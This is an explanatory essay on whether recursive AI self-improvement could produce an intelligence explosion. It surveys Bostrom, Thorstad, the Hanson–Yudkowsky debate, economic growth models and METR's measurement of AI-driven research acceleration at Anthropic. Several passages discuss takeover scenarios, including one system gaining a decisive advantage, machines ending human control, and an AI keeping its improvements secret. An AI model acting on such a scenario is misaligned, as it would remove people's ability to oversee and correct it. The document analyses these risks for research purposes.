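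Bostrom thought it highly likely that the move from human-level AI to superintelligence would be "fast", meaning minutes, hours or days, or "moderate", meaning months or years. His fears about AI depend heavily on this speed. *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017), a rebuttal of his book, summarizes his argument that low recalcitrance, meaning that the AI's intelligence is easy to improve, leads to an intelligence explosion. The explosion gives one system a decisive advantage over everyone else, and that system then determines what happens to humanity.

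Bostrom gives five reasons to expect low recalcitrance, and Thorstad objects to each.

- If the first human-level AI is a copy of a human brain, its designers could quickly simplify it or copy other people's brains. Thorstad agrees that the first improvements might be quick, but Bostrom himself concedes that the returns may soon diminish.
- An AI could become more capable by reading far more, for example everything in the Library of Congress. Thorstad answers that humanity already has the Library of Congress, and it "has only taken us so far". This is a little unfair, because no single person has read it. But AI companies have already trained their models on much of what people have written, so a good part of this easy gain is behind us.
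- More or faster computers could run more or faster AIs. Thorstad answers that computers have improved enormously for decades without setting off an explosion.
- One clever idea might be all that is missing, in which case a lone programmer could find it. Thorstad says this is possible but that Bostrom gives no evidence for it.
- An AI's general reasoning might become good enough for it to work on its own improvement. Thorstad thinks this merely restates what Bostrom has to prove. In 2014 that was true, but companies can now measure how much their AI systems contribute to AI research.

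Bostrom also appeals to Moore's law. He asks readers to suppose that roughly constant effort has doubled the capacity of computer systems every 18 months. The same effort would then add 100 units in one period, 200 in the next and 400 in the one after, so each unit would take less effort than before, as his model assumes. Thorstad replies that computers with twice as many transistors are not twice as intelligent, and that the effort was far from constant, since the research needed to keep Moore's law going rose about eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. If Bostrom's suppositions are false, history gives us no reason to expect falling recalcitrance, and some reason to expect the opposite.

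### What Thorstad denies

Thorstad accepts for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may come close to human intelligence. He disputes the hypothesis that the general intelligence of self-improving machines will then grow at an accelerating rate until they are orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human and our fate depends on how we deal with them.

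That would require extraordinary growth. At 2 per cent a year, intelligence would take almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold. Even if it doubled every two years, it would take about twenty years. Growth that starts fast also tends to stop. World population had been growing faster and faster, and in 1960 a well-known model implied that it would become infinite by 2026. In 2019 the United Nations expected it to level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

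Thorstad has five reasons for doubt. They differ a great deal in how much they count against a modest speed-up.

**Extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence.** Thorstad thinks we should consider an intelligence explosion unlikely until believers give many excellent reasons to expect one. This is a fair objection to predictions of a thousandfold increase in intelligence, but it has little force against someone who expects AI to make AI research three times faster for a few years. A commenter on *Summary*, an online post about Thorstad's paper, replies that the world economy has grown at an accelerating rate for most of history, so continued acceleration wouldn't be extraordinary. But population growth also accelerated, and that acceleration eventually stopped.

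**Good ideas become harder to find.** Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked. Fishermen catch the easy fish first, and each of the rest takes longer to catch. A better fisherman would still have only the harder fish left, so AI researchers would have the same problem as human ones. The blog post *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* makes the same prediction about AI that improves itself.

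The commenter on *Summary* answers that progress can speed up even while each step gets harder. Suppose every doubling of ability takes three times as much research as the last. If the improved AI does research four times as fast, the next doubling takes three-quarters of the time. If it does research only twice as fast, the next doubling takes 1.5 times as long. Whether this objection rules out lasting acceleration therefore depends on the numbers. Thorstad accepts that harder ideas may not severely threaten progress slightly beyond current knowledge, but he argues that a small decline in returns becomes a large one over many rounds.

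**Bottlenecks.** If AI makes nine-tenths of a job almost instantaneous but can't speed up the remaining tenth, the whole job gets only ten times faster. Thorstad thinks AI research is likely to contain such steps, because improving hardware involves mines, factories and power stations. This is a strong objection to an explosion that takes days, but a tenfold speedup would still fit a decade of research into a year. If AI could speed up only half the work, research would at most double in speed.

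*AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) simulated a bottleneck of this kind. Its artificial researchers had to choose which hypotheses to test. The more intelligent ones chose better, but every test took the same time whoever ran it, and intelligence couldn't make up for slow tests. Even a researcher that always chose the best hypothesis needed 902 units of time when tests were slow, as in a physical laboratory, compared with 9.4 when they were a hundred times faster, as on a computer.

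Luuk built much of this result into the model by assuming that its researchers could not invent a quicker test, as clever chemists often do. The model still helps show that an explosion is most plausible in software, where an AI can try many changes in a day. An AI that needs new chips or new drugs has to wait for them.

**Physical limits.** Packing more transistors onto a chip makes it harder to cool, chip factories cost billions of dollars, and the best transistors are only about ten atoms wide. Limits like these would slow a loop that needs better chips, but they matter much less to the early stages of a loop that improves software on existing computers. They would eventually stop any loop, though probably not near human-level intelligence.

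**Exponential inputs bring linear gains.** Thorstad cites research on chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil reservoir modelling. In all five, computing power grew exponentially while performance improved at best linearly. If intelligence had grown in step with the number of transistors on a chip, computers would be 33 million times more intelligent than they were in 1972.

This objection also depends on the scale. Chess performance is measured by Elo rating, and a player rated 400 points above an opponent can expect to score about ten times as many points. If a program gains 400 points every decade, its rating rises linearly, but each decade's version can still expect to outscore the previous one by about ten to one. Thorstad invites his opponents to find a measure of ability that has grown exponentially. METR's time horizon, published after his paper, may be one, though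 it covers mostly software tasks. But companies needed exponentially more computing and money to achieve that growth, so it shows that large inputs can still bring large gains, not that the gains will accelerate by themselves.

### A weaker thesis

Walsh argued that superhuman AI might not lead to runaway growth, not that machines could never surpass us. Yampolskiy (2017), in *The Singularity May Be Near*, says he had made similar arguments himself but still leans towards expecting a singularity. They therefore disagree less than their papers' titles suggest.

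Several of Thorstad's critics now defend a more modest hypothesis than the one he attacks. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?*, a philosophical assessment of the recent criticism, concedes that the most extreme takeoffs are highly improbable. But it maintains that AI improving AI could, within a short time, change what these systems can do by enough to matter for safety. In *Rebooting the Singularity*, Tom Davidson of Forethought and a co-author similarly distinguish a weak version of the hypothesis from a strong one. They argue that the weak version has better arguments behind it and is nearly as worrying, but they also defend the strong version with a mathematical model and evidence from machine learning.

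Retreating to the weak version seems to me the right response to Thorstad, whose best arguments are about growth over many orders of magnitude. But it means giving up Bostrom's picture of a machine that takes over the world within days. Thorstad notes that if superintelligence emerged slowly, rival projects would have time to catch up and everyone else to react. Anyone who still expected a catastrophe would have to explain how less powerful machines could cause one. Even so, five years of progress in one year could leave governments and safety researchers far behind.

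In the discussion of *Summary*, one reader asks why the growth has to last. If machines could overtake us and take control in a few days, it would hardly matter to us that they levelled off the following week. The reply is that fast growth that soon stops can be impressive without being a break in history, as with population growth since 1800. That is a good argument against calling such growth a "singularity", but the reader is right that it could still end human control. Whether people stay in charge depends on how far ahead the machines are when they level off.

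The weak version also depends on copied AI researchers doing useful extra work. A critic of *Rebooting the Singularity* asks whether five copies of ChatGPT would give you ideas five times as good. A co-author replies that the copies would work on different problems, and imagines a machine that duplicates Ava, a talented researcher at a top laboratory. A company that keeps hiring engineers has to settle for worse ones, while every copy of Ava is as good as the first. The critic accepts this for a few copies but thinks a company staffed entirely by Avas would be a "groupthink factory". Both can be right, because the hundredth Ava could be worth much less than the second and still be worth having, especially if she costs almost nothing.

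### Hanson and Yudkowsky on how fast it would go

The economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated this at length in 2008 on the blog Overcoming Bias. They agreed that machines would transform the world, but Yudkowsky thought one AI project might cross a threshold and leave all the others behind. As Luuk quotes him, self-improvement past that point "reaches superintelligence on a timescale of weeks or less". People call this scenario "foom".

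Hanson thinks minds are like cities. People improve a city a little at a time, in thousands of places. Its roads, shops, laws and habits all depend on one another, so nobody makes it much better all at once by discovering a theory of cities. *Criticisms of intelligence explosion*, a collection of objections and replies, quotes his view that "very general and useful theories are quite rare". If he is right, an AI trying to improve itself would find many small improvements rather than a single theory that made it much better.

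The same collection quotes the researcher Katja Grace on why one project would struggle to pull ahead. She suggests that humans took over from other species because species hardly share useful information with one another. A chimpanzee, for example, can't copy whatever makes a human brain better. Companies, however, can learn from their rivals by hiring their staff, reading their papers and buying their products.

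The collection replies that an explosion doesn't need a single great insight. An AI could find thousands of small improvements quickly, because it would be fast and could copy itself, and it might also keep them secret. This is a good answer to the comparison with cities, since a city that rebuilt itself a thousand times a day would change rapidly even if every change was small. The argument about secrecy is less convincing, because a company has to let people use its AI to make money from it, and its rivals can then study what the AI does.

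If Yudkowsky is right, the leader's advantage should grow abruptly once its AI takes over the research, abilities should jump in many fields together, and the rest of the economy might look fairly normal until shortly before then. If Hanson is right, progress should come from many sources, rivals should stay close, and different abilities should improve at different times. The economy should also speed up along with AI, because many firms would be contributing to the improvements and buying the results.

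So far, Yudkowsky and Hanson have each been right about something. One general method, training large neural networks on huge amounts of data, has improved translation, programming and mathematics together, which counts against Hanson's claim that such methods are rare. But the improvement took years and a great deal of money, and OpenAI and Anthropic have alternated at the top of METR's chart, which is much closer to what Hanson expected. Yudkowsky can fairly reply that his prediction concerns what happens after AI takes over the research, and that people still direct most of it. The best test will be whether the company that hands over the most research to its AI starts to get further and further ahead of the others.

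## When self-improvement speeds up and when it fizzles

Hanson and Yudkowsky argued mostly by analogy, comparing AI to cities or to a nuclear chain reaction. Economists and computer scientists have instead written the self-improvement loop as an equation, which reduces much of the disagreement to the size of one number.

### The growth equation

Let A be some measure of how good AI is. The simplest equation for a loop in which AI improves AI is

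dA/dt = kA^r

The left side is how fast A is rising. The constant k sets the overall pace, and the feedback exponent r determines how much a better AI speeds up further improvement. If r is 1, an AI that is twice as good gains twice as much per year, so A keeps growing by the same percentage each year. If r is above 1, the percentage rises as the AI gets better, and growth becomes explosive. If r is below 1, the percentage falls as the AI gets better.

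Suppose A starts at 1 and k is 1 a year.

| Time | r = 0.8 | r = 1 | r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2.5 | 2.7 | 3.1 |
| 2 years | 5.4 | 7.4 | 13 |
| 3 years | 10 | 20 | 98 |
| 4 years | 19 | 55 | 3,125 |
| 5 years | 32 | 148 | infinite |

Even when growth fizzles, as it does with r at 0.8, A rises 32-fold in five years, although its percentage growth rate halves over that time. With r at 1.2, A becomes infinite at year five, which hardly anyone expects to happen. The equation might describe the early years well and then stop applying, just as exponential growth describes a bacterial population until the food runs out.

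The table also shows that an explosion would be hard to recognize early. After one year the three values of A are 2.5, 2.7 and 3.1, and nobody can measure AI precisely enough to be sure which is right.

### Where the exponent comes from

Most recent models start from one that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is how productive each of them is. The exponent λ allows for researchers duplicating one another's work. Twice as many researchers make twice as much progress if λ is 1, but only 1.4 times as much if λ is 0.5. The exponent β allows for ideas getting harder to find. If β is 0.5, the growth rate that the same researchers can achieve is about 30 per cent lower each time technology doubles.

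With a fixed number of researchers, percentage growth therefore keeps falling. Jones argues that technology has grown steadily anyway because it supported a growing population, which supplied more researchers.

AI could supply them much faster. Suppose AI can already do research as well as a person, and let A measure how efficiently it runs, so that doubling A lets the same computers run twice as many AI researchers. If C is the amount of computing power, then L = C × A. Toby Ord, of the University of Oxford, puts this into Jones's equation in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*:

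dA/dt = δ C^λ A^λ A^(1−β) = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

This is the growth equation again, with k = δC^λ and r = 1 + λ − β. Growth is explosive when λ > β, because the extra researchers then more than make up for new ideas becoming harder to find.

For example, if λ is 0.7 and β is 0.5, then when efficiency doubles, twice as many AI researchers do 1.62 times as much research, but ideas are 1.41 times as hard to find. So the percentage growth rate rises by 15 per cent, and r is 1.2. If λ is 0.5 and β is 0.7, the percentage growth rate falls by 13 per cent, and r is 0.8. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) explains that models of the whole economy behave similarly if machines can do the work of people.

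Computing power affects only k, so a company that buys more computers speeds up the whole process without changing r. A loop that was going to fizzle will still fizzle. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, reaches the same conclusion with a different model. He adds that fast progress is poor evidence of a self-amplifying loop, since a laboratory might be advancing quickly just because it spends a lot.

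### How fast ideas get harder to find

The best-known evidence on β comes from Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and two other economists, in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). They found that fields such as computer hardware, farming and drug development needed far more research than before to keep up the same rate of progress. David Thorstad draws on the same pattern to argue that good ideas run out.

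But, as one of Thorstad's critics pointed out, this needn't prevent an explosion. The eighteenfold rise Thorstad cites in the research behind Moore's law, from 1971 to 2014, is roughly four doublings. If the number of transistors on a chip doubled every two years, it doubled about 21 times over the same period, or about five times for each doubling of research effort. If better chips could do all the research themselves, they would supply far more than was needed to keep the doublings going. But part of that effort was spending on equipment, which AI researchers couldn't replace just by thinking.

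When research effort and technology both grow steadily, technology doubles λ/β times for each doubling of effort. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) call this ratio r. It isn't the same number as 1 + λ − β, but both are above 1 in exactly the same cases. The paper's 22 authors include Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth, who have argued for several years that better software alone could cause an intelligence explosion, and the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

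Their figures come from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, in which Ho and Whitfill estimated the ratio for three areas of AI research. The central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9, all above the threshold. However, the 90 per cent intervals are 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2, so in two of the three areas the data are also compatible with a fizzle.

Chan and colleagues then calculate what would happen once AI did all the research. They use the average estimates, λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, and assume that the first doubling of efficiency takes 4.5 months, as it does now. Each later doubling takes 76 per cent as long as the one before, so the next three take 3.4, 2.6 and 2.0 months. After about 17 months, progress would be ten times as fast as today. If the doublings kept getting shorter at this rate, infinitely many would fit into 19 months.

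The λ of 1.40 is odd, because Jones introduced λ to allow for duplicated work, which should keep it from going above 1. At 1.40, doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. The odd value matters less than it seems to, because if λ were 1 and β were 0.72, the ratio would be the same and the tenfold speed-up would take about 23 months instead of 17.

The value of λ matters much more for what happens when full automation begins. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about ten trillion tokens, or fragments of text, a day, and that a researcher's daily work takes about half a million tokens. If expert-level AI cost no more to run than today's systems, OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten. Leading companies currently employ thousands. *GATE* (2025), a model of AI automation, cites an estimate of about 0.4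 for λ, based on the chess program Stockfish, which provides by far the best data. At that value, a thousandfold increase in researchers would make progress 16 times as fast. With λ at 1.40, it would make progress about 16,000 times as fast, which is not credible. The 17-month calculation avoids this result only because it starts from today's pace and leaves out the sudden increase in researchers.

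Chan and colleagues warn that economists have tested such models only where growth was a few per cent a year. They also think the estimates of r could be too high, because software improved while companies were rapidly adding computing power. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings large gains only when a company has a lot of computing power. The estimates may therefore credit researchers with some gains that came from the added computing power. But most estimates also leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, and including them would raise r.

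Counting researchers is also a problem. Ho and Whitfill used the number of people who had published papers in each area. If useful ideas came partly from people in neighbouring fields, and the number of those people grew at a different rate, the estimate will be wrong. Ho and Whitfill think the debate rests on shakier data than most people realize, and that experiments would do most to improve it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind report, also calls the evidence inconclusive, but treats explosive growth in software as plausible enough to prepare for. It cites a survey in which AI researchers gave a median 20 per cent chance of explosive growth within two years of human-level machines.

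### Whether more AI labour can replace experiments

The calculation so far leaves out experiments. Testing an idea for a better model usually means training one, which takes computing power. A million AI researchers sharing a fixed number of computers might spend most of their time waiting.

How much this would slow them depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. Suppose wages double relative to the price of computing. If σ is 2, companies will use four times as much computing per researcher. If σ is 0.5, they will use only 1.4 times as much, because extra computers are of little use without extra people.

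Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out what happens if AI can do all the labour but the amount of hardware stays fixed. If σ is above 1, AI labour can replace experiments, and the loop explodes if λ is larger than β, as before. If σ is below 1, research effort has a ceiling, however many AI researchers there are, and the loop stalls unless ideas get easier to find as technology advances. Whitfill and Wu find it implausible that ideas get easier to find, since human researchers could then have set off an explosion without AI.

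Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the wages, staff numbers and computing of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers, and the companies bought far more of it. Taken at face value, this gives a σ of 2.58, which would make an explosion possible. But the largest models also grew, so experiments at close to their scale became more expensive. When Whitfill and Wu counted these large experiments instead of raw computing power, σ came out at −0.10. Negative values are impossible in their model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra researchers were useless without extra experiments.

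Neither result is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations, one for each company in each year. They also had no figures for how much computing most of the companies used for research. They took a ratio from a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research computing as on training in 2024, and applied it to every company and year. This assumption keeps the number of large experiments a company could run constant, so the data can't show how companies respond when that number changes.

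Sceptics often use values of σ from elsewhere in the economy. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), in which Davidson replies to them, gives the standard formula:

speed of progress = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

K is computing power and L is research labour, both set to 1 today, and the formula gives them equal weight. The table shows what happens when K stays at 1 and L increases.

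| σ | Speed with 1,000 times the labour | Highest possible speed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 times today's | No limit |
| 0.83 | 10 times | 32 times |
| 0.71 | 5 times | 6 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 2 times |

Small differences in σ therefore matter a lot. The research group Epoch AI cited an estimate of about 0.7 for American manufacturing and argued that if σ had that value, an explosion would fizzle out before software became ten times as efficient.

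Davidson thinks manufacturing is a poor guide to AI research. Economists usually estimate σ from cases where the ratio of labour to equipment varies about twofold, whereas AI could multiply research labour by thousands or millions. Their estimates also concern more workers, not more intelligent ones. In a survey he cites, the median guess of eight AI researchers was that a company would progress six times as fast if all its researchers were as good as its best one instead of its median one. He also thinks it implausible that unlimited superintelligent researchers could speed up progress only sixfold, since they could design better experiments and stop unpromising ones early. These judgements are guesses, as is the assumption that AI research works like manufacturing.

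His strongest argument is that better software also reduces the computing each experiment needs. If an algorithm needs half as much computing, a laboratory can run twice as many tests on the same machines. Labour and experiments then grow together, so it no longer matters whether one can replace the other. The condition is again that λ is larger than β.

This works only if small experiments are informative enough. A company will also use more efficient software to train more capable models, so experiments nearly as large as its best model may remain just as scarce. Davidson answers that training runs grew faster than the world's supply of AI computing over the past ten years, which made such experiments scarcer, and that progress didn't slow. But that supply was growing very fast, so the past decade can't show what would happen if it stopped growing. Chan and colleagues think nobody has the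 data to settle this. Davidson tentatively estimated a 10 to 40 per cent chance that software improvements alone would multiply effective compute 100,000-fold in less than a year.

Work that still needs people may also be a bottleneck. In a simulation in *The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026), better AI cut the human effort per decision by more than half, but doubling a project's size still doubled the human effort. This follows almost directly from Liang's assumption that a fixed share of decisions needs human judgement. That share will shrink if AI keeps taking over more kinds of decision, and theoretical work by Davidson and three economists suggests that an explosion is then possible if automation advances quickly enough.

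### Generation time

The growth equation treats improvement as continuous. In practice, AI improves in rounds, because developers have to design, train, test and deploy each model before it can help with the next one. Ord showed in August 2026 that the length of these rounds, called the generation time, determines whether growth can reach infinity by a definite date.

Each round adds a finite amount to A, so A can become infinite by a certain date only if infinitely many rounds finish before then. If every round takes at least a day, at most 365 fit into a year, and A stays finite however large each gain is. It can still grow faster than any exponential. If an AI's ability were squared in every round, it would go from 10 to 100, then to 10,000, then to 100 million.

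Growth can therefore reach infinity in a finite time only if the rounds shrink towards zero fast enough. If they take 1 year, then 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the total time grows without limit, so infinitely many rounds can't all finish by any date. But if they take 1 year, then 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, infinitely many finish in under 20 months. Growth then reaches infinity even if each round adds only a little, as long as the gains add up without limit.

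In the smooth equation, every r above 1 leads to infinity. Ord concludes that once rounds take time, growth is normally faster than exponential but never becomes infinite. Ray Kurzweil had also expected this kind of growth. He preferred an equation in which A grows in proportion to A × log(A), because he could not see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge.

The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described the clearest example of shrinking rounds in 1985, well before Yudkowsky used the same reasoning to predict a singularity by 2021. Once AI does the research that makes computers faster, each doubling in speed halves the time to the next. If the first takes two years, the total is

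2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 4 years

so computers would become infinitely fast by year four.

Now suppose that no round can take less than 0.25 years, perhaps because a chip factory needs that long to change its equipment. The first four doublings finish after 3.75 years and the fifth at exactly four, when computers are 32 times as fast as at the start. Their speed then keeps doubling four times a year, a 16-fold annual increase, and by year six they are about 8,000 times as fast as at the start. The minimum prevents the speed from ever becoming infinite, but people would probably still struggle to keep up with the change.

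Each round of self-improvement seems very likely to have some minimum length. Designing a successor to today's best chip-making machines might take decades, and training a leading model can take three months or more. An AI can rewrite the software around itself in seconds, but Ord expects the gains from that to run out quickly unless the model improves too. He thinks an explosion might go through several phases. Growth would speed up as AI replaced people and shortened the rounds, hold at a very high percentage rate once the rounds couldn't get much shorter, and finally level off. He also points out that even a constant tenfold speed-up of AI research, without any explosion, could be dangerous.

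Burtsev finds a similar limit. In his model, if an improvement leads to 1.5 further improvements of the same size in the next development cycle, and a cycle takes six months, its effect can grow at most 2.25-fold a year. This limit holds however much research a laboratory does, unless the cycle gets shorter. The amplification can also end when further progress becomes too hard.

He adds that companies can create an explosion together that none of them could sustain alone. If each improvement at one company led to 0.6 further improvements there, its effect would die out. But if it also led to 0.6 at a rival that learned from it, and the rival's improvements had the same effects in return, each improvement would lead to 1.2 others in total. A regulator who checked each company separately would miss this.

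### What the models leave out

All these equations need a number for A, but there is no agreed measure of intelligence. The model that gave r = 1 + λ − β avoids this problem by measuring efficiency instead, so it describes a growing number of AI researchers who never become more able. Ord calls this a labour explosion rather than an intelligence explosion. He thinks the model may understate what could happen, since companies could also use the research to make their AI more intelligent. Greater numbers may not make up for lower ability. For example, a million mediocre physicists might never have found the theory of relativity.

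The estimates of r don't quite fit the model either. They measure how much less computing it takes to train a model of a given ability, whereas the number of AIs that can do research depends on how much computing it takes to run one. Nobody knows whether research improves the two at similar rates. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates two effects of better technology: AI does more research with the same computing power, and fewer tasks remain that only people can do. Its model leaves out the possibility that a shortage of computing for experiments or training holds back progress.

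A poorly chosen measure can even become infinite without meaning much. Suppose A is the average time an AI works before making a mistake. If the AI stops making mistakes, A becomes infinite, but the AI's success rate has only reached 100 per cent. Ord notes that METR's time horizon behaves in much the same way. An AI with an infinite horizon would be perfectly reliable at tasks like METR's, but it might still be unable to learn a new subject or have an original idea.

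The equations also assume that AI researchers can tell an improvement from a mistake. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, surveyed 1,250 papers and found that every method of self-improvement depends on some way of judging the results, which is why such methods work best in mathematics and coding. Without outside feedback, language models mostly fail to correct their own reasoning, and trying can make their answers worse. A laboratory can quickly test whether new code runs faster, but however many AI researchers it has, it may need months to find out whether a model has better judgement.

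## How far AI already speeds up AI research

In October 2026, staff at Anthropic estimated that AI made them about 12 times as productive. Its engineers had produced eight times as much code in the second quarter as in 2024, and its models were improving about twice as fast as a year before. The figures differ so much mainly because they measure different things. Four questions are easy to confuse:

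1. How much faster does a person finish a particular task?
2. How much more does a researcher get done overall?
3. How much faster do the company's models improve?
4. Do the better models speed up research again, so that progress keeps accelerating by itself?

Suppose a researcher spends a tenth of her week writing scripts, and AI makes her ten times as fast at it. She gets only about 10 per cent more done. Her company's models may improve no faster if she spends the saved hours waiting for a training run. Even if they do, the gain happens only once unless the improved models make her faster again.

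### From faster tasks to more research

People are bad at judging how much AI speeds them up. In early 2025, METR ran a trial that randomly assigned whether open-source developers could use AI on each task. The developers thought AI had made them about 20 per cent faster, but it had made them about 20 per cent slower. METR researcher Thomas Kwa recalls this result in his July 2026 note, *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x*.

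METR began a second trial that August, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. In February, METR (2026) reported an effect of only about 4 per cent among the new recruits, with a margin of error that included zero. It still thought that AI had probably sped developers up, because the trial missed many of the people and tasks that AI helped most. By then many developers were so unwilling to work without AI that METR couldn't run a proper trial, a problem that grows as AI becomes more useful.

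Kwa's note approaches the problem from the other end. Anthropic had reported the eightfold rise in code, and he asked how much more research it implied. He used a standard formula from economics:

research output = code^β × other work^(1−β)

Here β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before they had AI, which Kwa takes to be half. If they produce eight times as much code and the same amount of everything else, their output rises by

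8^0.5 × 1^0.5 = 2.83 times

Extra code brings less and less benefit, since someone still has to decide what to test and work out what the results mean.

The formula assumes that coding can replace other work to a moderate degree. Kwa also tried other values for this elasticity of substitution, σ.

| σ | Coding speed-up needed | Time spent coding | Total output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 times |
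| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 times |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 times |
| 3 | 4.2 times | 95% | 3.07 times |

Total output hardly changes with how well code substitutes for other work. If code were a poor substitute, researchers would spend little time on it, so they could write eight times as much only if AI had made them 23 times as fast at coding. They would then have far more time for everything else. If code were a good substitute, they would code nearly all day, and a much smaller speed-up would explain the same amount of code.

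The weak point in this estimate is the count of lines of code. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which contains the eightfold figure, warns that the figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. AI may use more lines to do the same job. In METR's first trial, developers added between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. If Anthropic's code is 1.83 times as long as it needs to be, the real increase is 4.4-fold and output only about doubles. Researchers may also write programs they hardly need, because writing them has become quick and fun. Kwa's best guess is that coding agents multiply a researcher's output by about 2.5. Some of his colleagues at METR disagree, and he notes that Claude checked his mathematics but no other person did.

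More output per researcher doesn't speed up the models by the same amount, because research also needs computing power for experiments. Kwa borrows a rough rule from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

pace of research = (researcher output)^0.55 × (computing power)^0.45

With the same computers, 2.83 times the output gives 1.77 times the pace of progress, and doubling the pace would take about 3.5 times the output. So writing eight times as much code may not even double the pace. In April 2026 Anthropic said that AI's help was "well short of" doubling its overall pace, which could be true even if each researcher gets more than twice as much done.

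### What METR found at Anthropic

The best evidence on the pace itself is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. METR interviewed about 15 people and examined internal data on test scores, training, staff numbers and the use of AI agents. It took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of Anthropic's models. Anthropic withheld a few things it considered too sensitive.

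METR's main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. After weighing its other evidence, METR judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

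The interval doesn't cover all of the uncertainty. Bot Mutiny reports that METR's estimate ranged from 1.1, which would be hardly any acceleration, to 2.9 when it made other reasonable choices in the analysis. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. The lower figure may mean that Anthropic's earlier scores understated its progress, making the recent rise look too steep, or that Anthropic's competitors tune their models more closely to benchmarks, making the comparison misleading. METR couldn't tell which explanation was right.

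Part of the acceleration is also hidden from outsiders. Anthropic estimated the acceleration at 1.7 in the documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's estimate was higher because it included models that Anthropic had not yet released.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, but calls this very uncertain. If the pace has doubled, it would have risen by only 20 per cent without AI's help, so AI multiplies it by about 1.7. Kwa's calculation implies a similar figure, 1.77, even though he started from code and METR started from test scores. The match is encouraging but may be luck, since each number depends on a guess.

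Staff at Anthropic gave much higher figures. In informal Slack polls, users of the company's most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as without AI. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, this was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because people had put little effort into their answers and speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company equally.

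Staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting them and seldom by contributing on its own, though METR saw signs that independent contributions would soon matter more. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in a statement in ETV Bharat that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He said METR had found that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training by itself, but that the pace could accelerate further by default.

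METR also looked for bottlenecks and saw no sign that a shortage of ideas, data or computing power, including computing power for experiments, would stop further progress in the next 12 months. This finding is directly relevant to the economists' dispute over experiments, but METR is not confident in it and changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times as it received more detailed information.

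Outsiders can't check most of this because Anthropic cut most of the key evidence from METR's report, which originally ran to about 100 pages. McCandlish said the removed material was commercially sensitive and could give other companies "a roadmap" for going faster. This is a reasonable concern for anyone who thinks faster AI development is dangerous, but withholding the material also helps Anthropic against its competitors. METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal. Even with all the evidence, researchers at METR and Anthropic were unsure how to fit it together.

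One reason to take METR's judgement seriously is that its staff had expected otherwise. They had thought an acceleration would be surprising, because improvements get harder to find and progress had depended so much on adding computing power. The blogger Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

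### What the companies report about themselves

Before METR's assessment, most of the evidence came from the companies. *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI* (Shibu, 2025) reports that 132 Anthropic engineers, surveyed by the company in August 2025, said they could fully hand over at most 20 per cent of their tasks. By March 2026, the median respondent to another Anthropic survey claimed to produce four times as much with AI as without it. In May, METR (2026) judged that a staff survey in one of Anthropic's risk reports provided little evidence about risk, partly because the sample was small and people find such questions hard to answer accurately.

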